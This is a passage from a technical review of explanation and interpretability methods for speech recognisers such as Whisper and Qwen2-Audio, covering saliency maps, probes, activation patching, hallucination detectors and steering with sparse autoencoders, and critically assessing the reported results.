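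| Recordings and rule | Compared with | Fault localisation | Causal | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, loose | Sphinx | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Common Voice, loose | DeepSpeech | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| TIMIT, loose | Sphinx | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| TIMIT, loose | DeepSpeech | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Common Voice, strict | Sphinx | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Common Voice, strict | DeepSpeech | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
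| TIMIT, strict | Either | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The agreement of 0.98 under the strict rule is only slightly better than chance because the explanations are so large. The causal method kept 92% of the frames in the original experiment, and a set that large will contain about 92% of any other set, even one drawn at random. The explanation also doesn't narrow down which audio the transcript depends on. In a five-second recording it leaves out 0.4 seconds, which could easily be the pauses between words.

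Large explanations also inflate some of the scores under the loose rule. For the TIMIT recordings, LIME kept 44% of the frames for Google and 76% for each of the other two. A random 76% of the frames would include about 76% of those kept for Google, and the measured agreement was 84% and 82%. The causal method has the lowest agreement under this rule and also the smallest explanations, and Wu concludes that there is a trade-off between the two measures.

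The threshold has a large effect on an explanation's size, so the size means little without the rule that produced it. On a smaller sample of 20 recordings, the causal explanations for Google kept 30% of the frames when the required cosine similarity between sentence embeddings was 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.75. They kept 93% when no word could change, and 68% when the word error rate could reach 50%.

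Wu takes the smaller explanations for Google's service as a sign that it can transcribe accurately from fewer frames. That is plausible, but this ability depends on how well a system copes with gaps in the audio. X-ASR plays the selected frames to the recogniser with silence in between, so a system that handles gaps badly will need more frames, even if it relies on the same sounds as other systems when the recording is intact.

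An explanation of the entire transcript is also almost certain to be large, so explaining one word or one sound is more useful.

### Checking against hand-labelled sounds

Nobody can look up which audio a recogniser used for a word, so there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. In the TIMIT speech dataset, linguists marked by hand where each phoneme (individual speech sound) begins and ends, and these marks can serve as a substitute. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used them to test LIME on a phoneme recogniser built with Kaldi, an open speech toolkit. They took the same sentence from all 630 TIMIT speakers and explained every phoneme in the output.

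To explain the "d" in an output, they silence random segments of the recording, transcribe each variant, and line its output up with the original one. A variant gets the label 1 if the "d" is still in its place and 0 if not. LIME then fits its linear formula to the labels, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original recording, and ranks the segments by their constants. They tried three versions:

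- Plain LIME silences segments anywhere in the recording and uses the linguists' own segments, which average 78 milliseconds.
- LIME-WS uses the same segments but silences only those within a window, which slides along the recording from left to right.
- LIME-TS also uses a sliding window but cuts the recording into equal slices of 70 milliseconds, so it needs no linguists.

The table shows how often the true segment came first, or in the top three or five, with the result of a random ranking in brackets:

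| Method | Speakers | First | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | All | 40% (0%) | 62% (6%) | 67% (13%) |
| | Women | 35% | 54% | 59% |
| | Men | 42% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | All | 49% (3%) | 76% (9%) | 83% (15%) |
| | Women | 43% | 72% | 81% |
| | Men | 50% | 77% | 84% |
| LIME-TS | All | 86% (3%) | 96% (12%) | 97% (16%) |
| | Women | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| | Men | 86% | 96% | 97% |

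All three are far better than random. Silencing segments that are close together helps, probably because a variant with silences scattered across the whole sentence gives LIME little information about any one phoneme.

LIME-TS's lead over LIME-WS is harder to interpret because the scoring favours LIME-TS. Its equal slices rarely line up with the linguists' marks, and nearly 40% of the true segments overlap more than one slice, usually two. Wu and colleagues count a success if any overlapping slice ranks high enough, so LIME-TS usually has two chances on these phonemes, while LIME-WS has one. They acknowledge that this probably raises LIME-TS's score. The random ranking's top-three figure rises from 9% to 12%, which gives a rough idea of the benefit.

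Long slices may also have an advantage because they count as hits even if the recogniser was responding to neighbouring sounds. For example, a 70-millisecond slice around a 20-millisecond sound also contains parts of the sounds next to it. Scoring every method by how many milliseconds of its top-ranked audio fall inside the true segment would remove both advantages.

The test also has a deeper limitation, because the recogniser may identify a sound using audio from outside the moment when the speaker makes it. A "d" is very short, and much of what identifies it is in how the following vowel begins. The recogniser also includes a model of which phonemes tend to follow which, so it may identify a phoneme partly from those around it. The test would count an explanation that correctly pointed to the vowel as a failure. It would also give a score of 100% to a program that looked up when each phoneme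 occurred without examining the recogniser.

An example from the same experiment shows that this can happen. The recogniser often mistook the vowel "er" for "uw", the vowel in "blue". For women, the segments that LIME-WS most often ranked in the top three for this error all came after the "er". They were the "d", the vowel following it, and the brief closure before it. Either the explanations were wrong or the recogniser was using later sounds, and the linguists' marks don't show which.

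Wu and colleagues also use this error to argue that explanations can reveal differences between groups of speakers. The error occurs at two places in the sentence. The top-ranked segments clustered around the earlier place for women but were split between the two for men. The errors followed the same pattern, with 64% of the women's at the earlier place and 47% of the men's, so a developer could find this difference by counting errors, without an explanation method.

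*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) describes a stricter test for sound classifiers, in which the cause of the label is built into the recording. The researchers computed tiny changes to the audio that flip a classifier's label, and kept only those in one, three or five patches, aligned exactly with the patches that LIME ranks. Since those patches flipped the label, a good explanation should find them all, but LIME rarely did. Deliberate attacks are unlike ordinary speech, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason not to read 96% as the share of explanations that are true.

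### Adding frequency with SPES

Silencing a frame removes all of its frequencies at once. But speech sounds differ in frequency as well as in time, and they can overlap with background noise at other frequencies. SPES, a method by Fucci and colleagues, therefore masks parts of the spectrogram and produces a separate map for each token.

SPES first groups neighbouring cells of the spectrogram that have similar energy, using an algorithm that usually finds the outlines of objects in photographs. The resulting patches tend to follow the shape of the sound, such as a band of resonance in a vowel. It does this at three levels of detail, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second. (Recordings longer than 7.5 seconds get no more patches than one of that length, so their patches are larger.)

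It then masks each patch with a probability of one half, runs the recogniser, and measures the divergence r between the original and new probabilities for the token. After 20,000 rounds, the value of each cell is

S = Σ_i r_i (1 − M_i) / Σ_i (1 − M_i)

where M_i is 0 if round i masked the cell and 1 if it did not. This is simply the average divergence over the rounds in which the cell was hidden. About half of the spectrogram is hidden in every round, so even an irrelevant cell has a high average, and SPES needs thousands of rounds to bring out the differences.

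Fucci and colleagues tested SPES on their own speech recogniser, using recordings of TED talks. In the deletion test from earlier, where higher is better, SPES scored 92.5 and masking single cells at random scored 71.4. Bubble Noise, an older method that covers the spectrogram in noise except for a few randomly placed ovals, scored 65.0. Replacing SPES's shaped patches with a regular grid lowered its score only to 90.7. Most of the gain over single cells therefore comes from hiding neighbouring cells together. The shaped patches add less than two points, though they also make the maps about a tenth more compact.

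The maps look consistent with phonetics. For the word "so", SPES gives high values above 4,000 hertz, where the hiss of an "s" has its energy. For "no", the peak is near 300 hertz, where the hum of an "n" lies. The high values for "so" lie at slightly higher frequencies for women than for men. Across the test set, cells within a word's time span had higher average values than cells outside it. The difference was statistically significant, but a small difference would have been too. *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025) further studies the sounds that recognisers use, based on the top 3% of cells in each SPES map. The researchers chose that cutoff by looking at the maps.

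Some tokens have no clear place in the audio. Fucci and colleagues found that the maps for some tokens, mostly punctuation marks, the end marker and the word "years", were scattered across the spectrogram. Punctuation isn't pronounced, and "years" often follows a number, so the recogniser may be predicting these tokens from its own earlier text.

SPES checks this with a second map, which shows how much each earlier token matters. It blanks out random sets of the earlier tokens' embeddings 2,000 times and computes the same average. The token just before the one being explained usually matters most. Other dependencies follow grammar. For example, a closing bracket depends on the opening one, and a question mark depends on an earlier "what".

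SPES puts its audio and text maps on a common scale from 0 to 1 to allow comparison, but the scaled maps can't show how much of a token came from the audio and how much from the text. SPES first standardises each map separately, giving both the same average and spread, which erases the overall size of the two effects. If blanking the text barely changed the probabilities while masking the audio changed them completely, the scaled maps would not show it. That comparison requires the raw divergences.

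### What cross-attention leaves out

Running a recogniser 20,000 times is slow. Papi and colleagues needed about 27 hours on one graphics card to make the maps for their smallest model, using a test set of around three hours of English speech. Transcribing the same speech and saving the cross-attention weights took two and a half minutes. The weights look like an explanation, and developers use them to work out when each word was spoken.

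Papi and colleagues tested how well the attention weights explain a transcript by comparing them with SPES maps. They trained an English-only recogniser with 125 million parameters for this test and also used two larger existing models, the bigger of which has 878 million. They took the maximum of each SPES map over all frequencies, which gave one value per time step, and computed the correlation between those values and the attention weights.

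Single attention heads matched the SPES maps poorly. In the smallest model, the best of the 48 heads had a correlation of 0.52 with the maps, and several in the early layers were close to zero. Averaging the heads within a layer gave 0.11 for the first layer and 0.59 for the last, while averaging over all the layers gave 0.58. Across the larger models, which also handle Italian and translation, the correlations for the best settings ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. For a quick map from attention, averaging the heads of the later layers is therefore better than relying on a single head.

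The mismatch arises partly because attention operates on the encoder's output, which already mixes information from different moments. A large weight on one time step may draw on a sound from half a second earlier. To remove this effect, Papi and colleagues made a second set of maps by blanking out the encoder's outputs instead of parts of the spectrogram. The correlations rose by 0.03 to 0.18 but still reached only 0.52 to 0.75.

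So the mixing of context explains only part of the gap. Another likely reason is that even a large attention weight adds almost nothing when the transformed encoder output it multiplies is close to zero. The SPES maps are also estimates, and random error in them would lower the correlation even if attention were a perfect guide.

Papi and colleagues read correlations as percentages, so 0.52 becomes 52%. This is how they get about half for the input and, at best, 52 to 75% for the encoder's output. Their figure of half is somewhat high, because statisticians usually square a correlation to find how much of the variation two quantities share. Squaring would give about 24 to 40% for the input and 27 to 56% for the encoder's output.

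Removing the top-ranked audio gives a more direct comparison, and higher scores are better:

| Map (smallest model) | Score |
|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 41.2 |
| SPES, reduced to time only | 52.9 |
| SPES, time and frequency | 91.3 |

Removing frequency information from the SPES map cuts its lead over attention from 50 points to 12. Most of the gap therefore arises because attention can only show which moments matter, not which frequencies. The remaining 12 points arise because the moments it highlights are less accurate than those SPES highlights.

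Finding which frequencies mattered may take fewer than 20,000 runs. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* (2026) introduces STAG, a method for language models that describe sounds in words. STAG uses the model's internal activations to estimate when the evidence for each token occurs, then hides one frequency band at a time, which takes one extra run per band. It located sound events better than ten other methods on four test sets. Like the phoneme test, these tests measure whether a map falls where people marked the sound, so they don't show whether the model used that part of the audio.

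### Weighting the attention that matters

If some heads are useful and others are noise, a weighted average should beat a plain one. *Listening with Attention* describes LEAF-X, which chooses the weights in several steps.

It begins by favouring heads that concentrate on a few moments. For a head whose attention over the T time steps is a_1, …, a_T, it computes the entropy H, which is low when the attention is concentrated and high when it is spread out, and turns it into a weight:

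H = −Σ_t a_t log a_t

w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

With Whisper's 1,500 time steps and τ = 1, a head gets a weight of 0.69 if it spreads its attention evenly over 10 steps, and 0.09 if it spreads it evenly over 750. The layer's map is the weighted average of its heads.

Concentrated attention isn't always relevant, though. Attention heads in many models put most of their weight on the first or last position regardless of the content, and the entropy formula would give such a head a nearly maximal score. LEAF-X can correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the size of its gradient, which estimates how much a small change in that weight would affect the token's log-probability.

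The next step, called rollout, passes the map from layer to layer:

R⁽¹⁾ = map of layer 1, R⁽ˡ⁾ = Π⁽ˡ⁾ R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

The matrix Π⁽ˡ⁾ represents the flow of attention in layer l, and the description allows more than one way to compute it. The explanation is the last result, scaled so that its values add up to 1.

An optional final step tests the layers by ablation (switching off a component to see what changes). LEAF-X bypasses the cross-attention of one layer at a time and records how much the token's loss (its negative log-probability) rises. It then combines the layers' maps, weighting each in proportion to the rise and ignoring any layer whose bypass made the token more likely. For Whisper large-v3, this takes up to 32 extra runs per token, still far fewer than SPES needs.

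None of these steps undoes the mixing in the encoder. LEAF-X matches each position in the encoder's output to a time in the recording as if the position held information only from that time, so a map can still highlight the wrong sound.

The table gives the results for Whisper large-v3 on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. SHAP estimates the average contribution of each part of the recording over many combinations of the other parts. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real recording. SaCo is an earlier method that also combines attention with gradients. The rows show the effect of removing the top-ranked audio, how much the map overlaps with the word's position, how concentrated the map is, how little it changes when the recording changes slightly, and how badly it predicts the effect of random changes (infidelity).

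| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Plain attention | SaCo | LEAF-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Overlap | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Concentration | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Stability | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

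LEAF-X does much better than LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on every measure, but its lead over SaCo is much less certain. The estimated variation between runs is 0.03 to 0.07 for removal and infidelity, so the gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 could be partly due to chance. Concentration is very weak evidence because LEAF-X favours concentrated heads by design, as its developers admit. Results for a second recogniser, Canary-Qwen, on TED talks follow the same pattern.

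The scores were also rescaled to between 0 and 1, which makes percentages hard to interpret. The headline figure of 32% better faithfulness would be different for the same maps if the rescaling had put zero elsewhere.

Taking out one component at a time shows which ones matter. Without the entropy weights, the removal score worsens from 0.45 to 0.57, about the same score as plain attention gets. It is 0.54 without rollout and 0.50 without the gradients. Without the layer ablation it is 0.48, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, so most users could probably skip that step.

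LEAF-X's developers recommend it as an aid to auditing. They describe all five measures as proxies, which do not prove that the highlighted audio was a sufficient cause of the token or that people should trust the map. The comparison also omits SPES, the most obvious rival. LIME scored worse than plain attention here, whereas SPES scored better than plain attention in Papi and colleagues' test, even without frequency information. Masking methods evidently differ a great deal, so we can't infer much from LIME's poor result about how LEAF-X would compare with the best of them. Until someone compares LEAF-X and SPES directly, SPES is the safer choice for a few important words, and LEAF-X is practical for hours of recordings.

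The developers suggest treating a diffuse map as a warning that the recogniser may have invented the word. They support this with selected examples but give no measured detection rate. The SPES results are a reason for caution, because commas and predictable words such as "years" also have diffuse maps, and most of them are correct. A diffuse map is still a good reason to listen to the recording again, especially if the word is a name, a number or a drug that the earlier text could not have predicted.

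## Looking inside a speech recogniser

A saliency map can trace the word "kitchen" to a particular half-second of audio. When a recogniser transcribes the hum of a fan as "thank you", or repeats one phrase hundreds of times, no such half-second accounts for the output, so an investigator has to examine the calculations inside the network. Glazer and colleagues did this for Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2-Audio, which are useful to compare because Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder unchanged but replaces its decoder with a much larger language model.

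Many of their methods work on the residual stream, the list of numbers passed from layer to layer at each position. Each layer adds its result to this list. Methods that only read these numbers, rather than intervening to change them, find correlations.

### Gender, accent and meaning in the encoder

Glazer and colleagues averaged each encoder layer's activations over a whole recording and trained a linear probe on the average. On 500 test recordings, the probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker's gender rose from 55.5% before the first layer to 94.6% at layer 25. When they asked Qwen2-Audio the speaker's gender, it answered correctly 87.8% of the time, so the encoder holds more information than the answers reflect.

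The reported accuracy for distinguishing four accents (Indian, New Zealand, South African and Welsh) is 97.0% at layer 22. This doesn't fit the paper's own layer-by-layer table, which gives 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25. Accuracy would have to rise 18 points in two layers and lose most of that gain in the next three. The table's figures for single accents are all even percentages, which suggests 50 test recordings per accent, or 200 in total, while the 97.0% comes from 337. The two results probably come from different experiments. Until someone explains the difference, about 80% is the safer figure, compared with 25% for guessing.

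To test whether the encoder also represents meaning, they synthesised spoken words from categories such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained probes to tell two categories apart. Accuracy at the last encoder layer averaged 85.6%, and they conclude that the encoder represents semantics as well as sound. But words in a category can also sound alike. Of the five categories with published averages, countries had the highest accuracy (91.2%), followed by professions (84.2%). Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and many professions in "-er". Sound can't fully explain the results, since academic subjects share endings too and reached only 73.0%. Testing the probes on made-up words with the same endings would show how much sound contributes.

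These results are all correlations, and the decoder may use none of this information.

### A detector for bad transcripts

The decoder reaches the end marker after producing the whole transcript, so its state there might indicate whether the transcript is accurate. Glazer and colleagues transcribed LibriSpeech's clean test recordings and selected some transcripts without errors and the 200 with the highest word error rates. A linear probe at decoder layer 22 distinguished the two groups with 93.4% accuracy. The best accuracy for Qwen2-Audio was 70.2%.

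The paper reports a total of 400 transcripts, but the 150 in the error-free group bring the count to only 350. Most of the accuracies in its layer-by-layer table are exact multiples of 1/90, and 90 would be the test share of a set of 300. With 90 test transcripts, the margin of error for the best layer's accuracy runs from roughly 86% to 97%, and choosing that layer after seeing the results raises the figure slightly.

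The choice of groups matters more. The probe was never tested on transcripts with one or two wrong words, so its 93.4% accuracy is unlikely to hold in ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 gets only about 2% of the words wrong on these recordings, so many of the 200 worst transcripts that make up the bad group probably contain ordinary mishearings in short sentences rather than hallucinations, meaning text with no counterpart in the audio.

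Rare errors are also hard to flag without many false alarms. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. If the probe kept its 93.4% accuracy on both good and bad transcripts, then among 10,000 transcripts it would flag about 93 of the 100 bad ones and about 650 of the 9,900 good ones, so about seven out of eight alarms would be false.

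*HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of probe on real speech. Annotators listened to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and marked any transcribed text without a phonetic counterpart in the audio. Seven recognisers disagreed on these clips, so they are harder than average. After training on part of this collection, the probe detected 49.1% of the transcripts in which Whisper large-v3 had hallucinated, and 57.8% of the transcripts it flagged did contain hallucinations.

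Its accuracy of 87.1% was numerically close to the original result, but a detector that never reported a hallucination would have scored about 85%, because the three figures together imply that only about 15% of the test transcripts contained one.

Reading the decoder's state at every token detects hallucinations better than reading it only at the end. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found 66.7% of the hallucinations this way, and 58.1% of the alarms were correct. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 62.1%, compared with 23.6% for a detector built on Whisper's own confidence values. Nearly all the hallucinations missed by this detector and two others were single words such as "was". Probes at the decoder's middle layers all did about equally well, so layer 22 has no particular advantage.

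Glazer and colleagues report a perfect score for another probe, which separated speech from non-speech at decoder layers 10 to 28. The task may be easier than it looks, because the probe could be detecting the text Whisper writes for noise instead of the noise itself. By the end marker the decoder has already written its text, and Whisper tends to write stock phrases for noise. Wang and colleagues found that it transcribed 55.2% of their city noise clips as "so".

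### When the decoder settles on a token

At its last layer, the decoder multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix E to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix at an earlier layer l:

z_t^(l) = E · r_t^(l)

Here r_t^(l) is the normalised residual stream at layer l and token position t. The token with the highest score in z_t^(l) is the one the decoder would output if it stopped at that layer.

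Glazer and colleagues applied the lens to 100 recordings in each of six languages. In both models, the final token's probability stayed low until about layer 20, then rose steeply to around 0.8. Around layer 25, the other leading candidates began to sound more like the final token. By then, the choice seems to be largely among words that sound alike, such as "rice" and "lice".

They call a token settled at the earliest layer where it takes first place and keeps it. Their printed formula leaves out the second condition:

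l* = min { l : argmax z_t^(l) = argmax z_t^(L) }

where L is the last layer. A token that led at layer 12, lost the lead at layer 13 and regained it at layer 24 would count as settled at layer 12. Anyone reimplementing the measure should add the missing condition.

Readings from early layers need particular caution. Whisper's top token has a probability of 1 at layer 1, but this certainty disappears over the next few layers. The decoder is very unlikely to have finished processing so early, so the value is probably an artefact of applying a matrix meant for the last layer to the first layer's output. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers can overwrite a top token, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top token.

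The lens only reads activations, so its results are correlations too. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) shows how to follow up with an intervention. The experiment uses questions that a model answers correctly with the audio and wrongly without it. The researchers copy activations from the run with audio into the run without it, one band of layers at a time, and check whether the model then answers correctly.

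### Skipping the encoder's last layers

The encoder has no vocabulary, so the logit lens doesn't directly apply to it. Glazer and colleagues instead take the activations from an intermediate encoder layer, apply the encoder's final normalisation, and pass them to the decoder in place of the encoder's usual output. They call this method the encoder lens and tried it on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

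Whisper's layers up to about 22 mostly produced empty transcripts or stray punctuation. Layers 20 to 27 sometimes produced fluent sentences that started like the recording and then diverged from it. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, the output often repeated itself in loops, which disappeared only in the last two layers.

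With Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared at some layer for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the sentence from a collection of acted emotional speech.

The comparison between the two models is evidence against reading these outputs as the encoder's partial interpretation of the recording. Both models use the same encoder, so the same recording produces the same intermediate activations. If one decoder turns these activations into silence and the other into a sentence about children, the difference must come from the decoders. The encoder lens is an intervention, but it mostly tests how a decoder responds to input unlike anything in its training. This is still relevant to hallucinations, which may arise when real audio gives the decoder similarly unfamiliar input.

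### Restoring a spoken word with noise

Activation patching runs a network on two inputs and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives a simple example with a sound classifier that correctly labels one recording "rain" and another "vacuum cleaner". Rerunning the classifier on the rain recording with one early component's activation from the vacuum cleaner run raises the "vacuum cleaner" score from 0.002 to 7.753 and changes the label. That activation evidently carries enough information to determine the label.

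Glazer and colleagues used patching to study errors caused by context. They synthesised 700 sentences containing an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. For these sentences they patched components one after another with activations from a run on white noise:

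ã = (1 − α) · a_sentence + α · a_noise

The constant α sets the strength of the patch. A case counted as restored if the transcript then contained the word actually spoken.

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Restored | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored through the encoder | 130 | 171 |
| Restored through the decoder | 126 | 147 |
| Restored through either one (implied) | 120 | 142 |

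The last row follows from the others, since 130 + 126 − 136 = 120. So a case evidently counted as restored if any one of the patches worked. Whisper has 160 components to patch, two in each of its 32 encoder layers and three in each of its 32 decoder layers, not counting single attention heads. If each patch had only a 1.4% chance of restoring the word, independently of the others, at least one would work in about 89% of cases. Real patches aren't independent, but the 88.9% is clearly a poor measure of how well any particular component works. The success rate of each component over all 153 sentences would be far more informative.

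Using noise as the source causes a second problem. In the vacuum cleaner example, the patch carries specific information, and the output changes to match it. White noise contains no information about lice, so a noise patch can only disturb the calculation. When two words have nearly equal scores, almost any disturbance may switch the output to the runner-up, which in these sentences is often likely to be the word actually spoken.

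Glazer and colleagues conclude that part of the bias towards expected words originates in the encoder. Their experiment shows that changing the encoder's activations can change the word, which is a causal result, but correcting an error at one point doesn't show that it began there. Patching the decoder worked almost as often as patching the encoder, and either patch worked for 120 of the 136 sentences.

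One further test is to apply the same noise patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly. If the patches spoil correct words about as often as they repair wrong ones, they are only disturbing the model indiscriminately. A second test is to insert encoder activations from the "white rice" context into a recording where "lice" appears in a neutral sentence. If the transcript changes to "rice", the encoder does carry the expectation of "rice".

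Other researchers already run controls of this kind. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which studies how audio-language models handle tone of voice, also patches a very early layer, where the swap should have no effect and has almost none. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results depend on the choice of corrupted input, the size of the patched component and the measure of success. Glazer and colleagues also do not report the word error rate after patching, so a patch might have restored "lice" but damaged the rest of the sentence.

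### One attention head and the repetition loops

Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. Loops are rare in transcripts of real speech, even when the speech is difficult. The HALAS annotators found loops in 0.5% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts and hallucinations of any kind in 23.8%. Loops become common when audio is missing. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) found that when 30% of the audio was masked, loops made up 35% of the words that Whisper large-v3 inserted and 86% of those that Whisper small inserted.

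Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause loops. They then went through the decoder's 32 layers, either replacing a component's activation with one from a normal recording or setting it to zero. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Within layer 18, changing just head 13, one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, stopped 78.1%.

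Changing self-attention, which connects the text tokens to one another, or the feed-forward components had no measurable effect. This serves as a control because it shows that not every disturbance stops the loops. The evidence for cross-attention is therefore stronger than the evidence for the encoder in the "lice" experiment.

The case for that one head is less secure. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, sets out what such a claim needs, using a small language model:

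- The software must switch off the right numbers. An attention layer mixes its heads' results before passing them on, so zeroing a slice of the mixed output removes a bit of every head. In Huang's test, the five most important heads according to this faulty method had none in common with the correct five.
- The head needs comparison with random heads, including others from the same layer.
- The recordings used to select the head must not be the ones used to measure its effect.

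Glazer and colleagues don't report these checks. They appear to have picked the best of 640 heads using the same recordings they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate the effect. Selection alone is unlikely to make a useless head look 78% effective, but the other heads in layer 18 might do nearly as well. The denominator is also unclear, because no whole number out of 102 gives 78.1%.

If all the percentages refer to the same recordings, the effects of layer 23 and head 13 overlap heavily, and changing either one alone would stop at least 65% of the loops (76 + 78 − 89). Both would then be places where a loop can be broken, but not necessarily where it starts. Glazer and colleagues suggest that cross-attention first stops tracking the audio and self-attention then keeps the repetition going. Their evidence, the change in the size of the activations during a loop, is correlational.

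They also suggest that developers could target these components "without degrading core performance", but give no word error rate to support this. That measurement is needed because a change could prevent loops by stopping the recogniser from transcribing anything.

### Sparse features in Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT, a speech encoder trained by filling in hidden stretches of audio. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activations as a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary here had 6,144 features, with about 50 active at each moment. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or whispering, and others to the beginning or end of speech.

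The paper reports that over half the features are stable, meaning that a second dictionary trained from a different random start contains a feature active at mostly the same moments. The published comparison covers only HuBERT. On speech, the share of stable features was 7% at layer 1, 48% at layer 7, 70% at layer 10 and 51% at layer 12. On environmental sounds, it was below half at every layer listed. For Whisper, the paper compares a dictionary only with an earlier stage of its own training, a much easier test.

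To test how neatly HuBERT's features separate sounds, researchers used recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet. They removed features in order of how well each identified the letter "A", retraining a classifier after each removal. The classifier could hardly recognise "A" after 19% of the features had gone, but it could still recognise the other vowels until 27% had gone. With ordinary regularisation, which discourages large weights in the classifier, removing 3 to 6% was enough to lose "A" while keeping the other vowels.

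This experiment removes information from the input of a separate classifier and does not change a recogniser's output, so it tests what a classifier can still detect and produces no word error rate. It also suggests that information about one vowel is spread over more than a thousand features, far from the ideal of one feature per sound.

In 92% of moments, at least one active Whisper feature was labelled with the phoneme being spoken. This figure has the same weakness as the "lice" count, because around 50 features are active at once, giving many chances for a match.

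### Steering away from hallucinations

Researchers can also use a dictionary to change what a recogniser does, which they call steering. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, first trained a linear classifier to predict from encoder features whether Whisper would treat a noise clip as speech. They then took the k features with the largest weights β_j and shifted each one against its weight:

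z_j′ = z_j − α · sign(β_j) · z̄_j

Here z_j is the feature's activation, z̄_j is its usual size and α is the steering strength. The autoencoder's decoder turns the shifted features back into an activation, which Whisper uses for the rest of its computation. Because steering is an intervention, it can test whether the features affect Whisper's output, whereas the classifier's success only shows a correlation.

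*AudioSAE* had tried a simpler version on Whisper small, shifting 100 features by a fixed amount. False speech detections fell from 37% to about 11%, averaged over three collections of noise, which is the 70% reduction the paper reports. The word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but made the recogniser useless, with a word error rate of 98.4%.

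Part of the 70% comes from inserting the autoencoder, which changes the activations slightly even without steering. That alone lowered false detections to about 30%, so steering accounts for a drop of roughly 60% from that level. The measure is also indirect, because it counts how often Whisper's internal estimate of the probability that a clip contains no speech falls below 50%, regardless of whether Whisper wrote any words.

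The later study used Whisper large-v3 as well, and compared its results with those of Wang and colleagues, who had worked on the decoder. Wang and colleagues masked self-attention heads 1, 6 and 11, or trained only those heads to stay silent on 105 hours of noise. The table shows how often each version failed on the same 8,732 clips of city noise, with the word error rates on LibriSpeech's clean and difficult recordings:

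| Change to Whisper large-v3 | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Wang) | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Mask three heads | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Retrain three heads | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Retrain the whole decoder | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| None (Aparin) | 95.98% | 2.11% | 4.02% |
| Steer raw activations, layer 32 | 90.21% | 4.11% | 6.73% |
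| Steer 10 features, layer 32 | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
| Steer 10 features, layers 26 and 32 | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |

The unmodified model has two rates because the two groups define a hallucination differently. Wang and colleagues count any transcript that isn't empty. Aparin and colleagues count a clip if it would pass Whisper's own filter, which uses the model's no-speech estimate and average confidence. Small differences between the two halves of the table are therefore not meaningful.

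The June study's main result is a fall from 86.88% to 27.33% across all its noise collections, achieved by steering at two layers. Steering only layer 32 reaches 29.03%. Adding the second layer improves this by less than two points and raises the word error rate on clean speech from 2.38% to 3.70%, so steering layer 32 alone is the better trade-off.

Steering makes the recogniser much worse at Chinese, which a developer who checked only English would have missed. On one test set, steering at both layers raises the character error rate (like word error rate, but counting characters) from 9.29% to 59.92%. Steering at layer 32 alone raises it to 42.87%. The autoencoder was probably not trained on Chinese speech, and inserting it roughly doubles the errors on average, even without steering.

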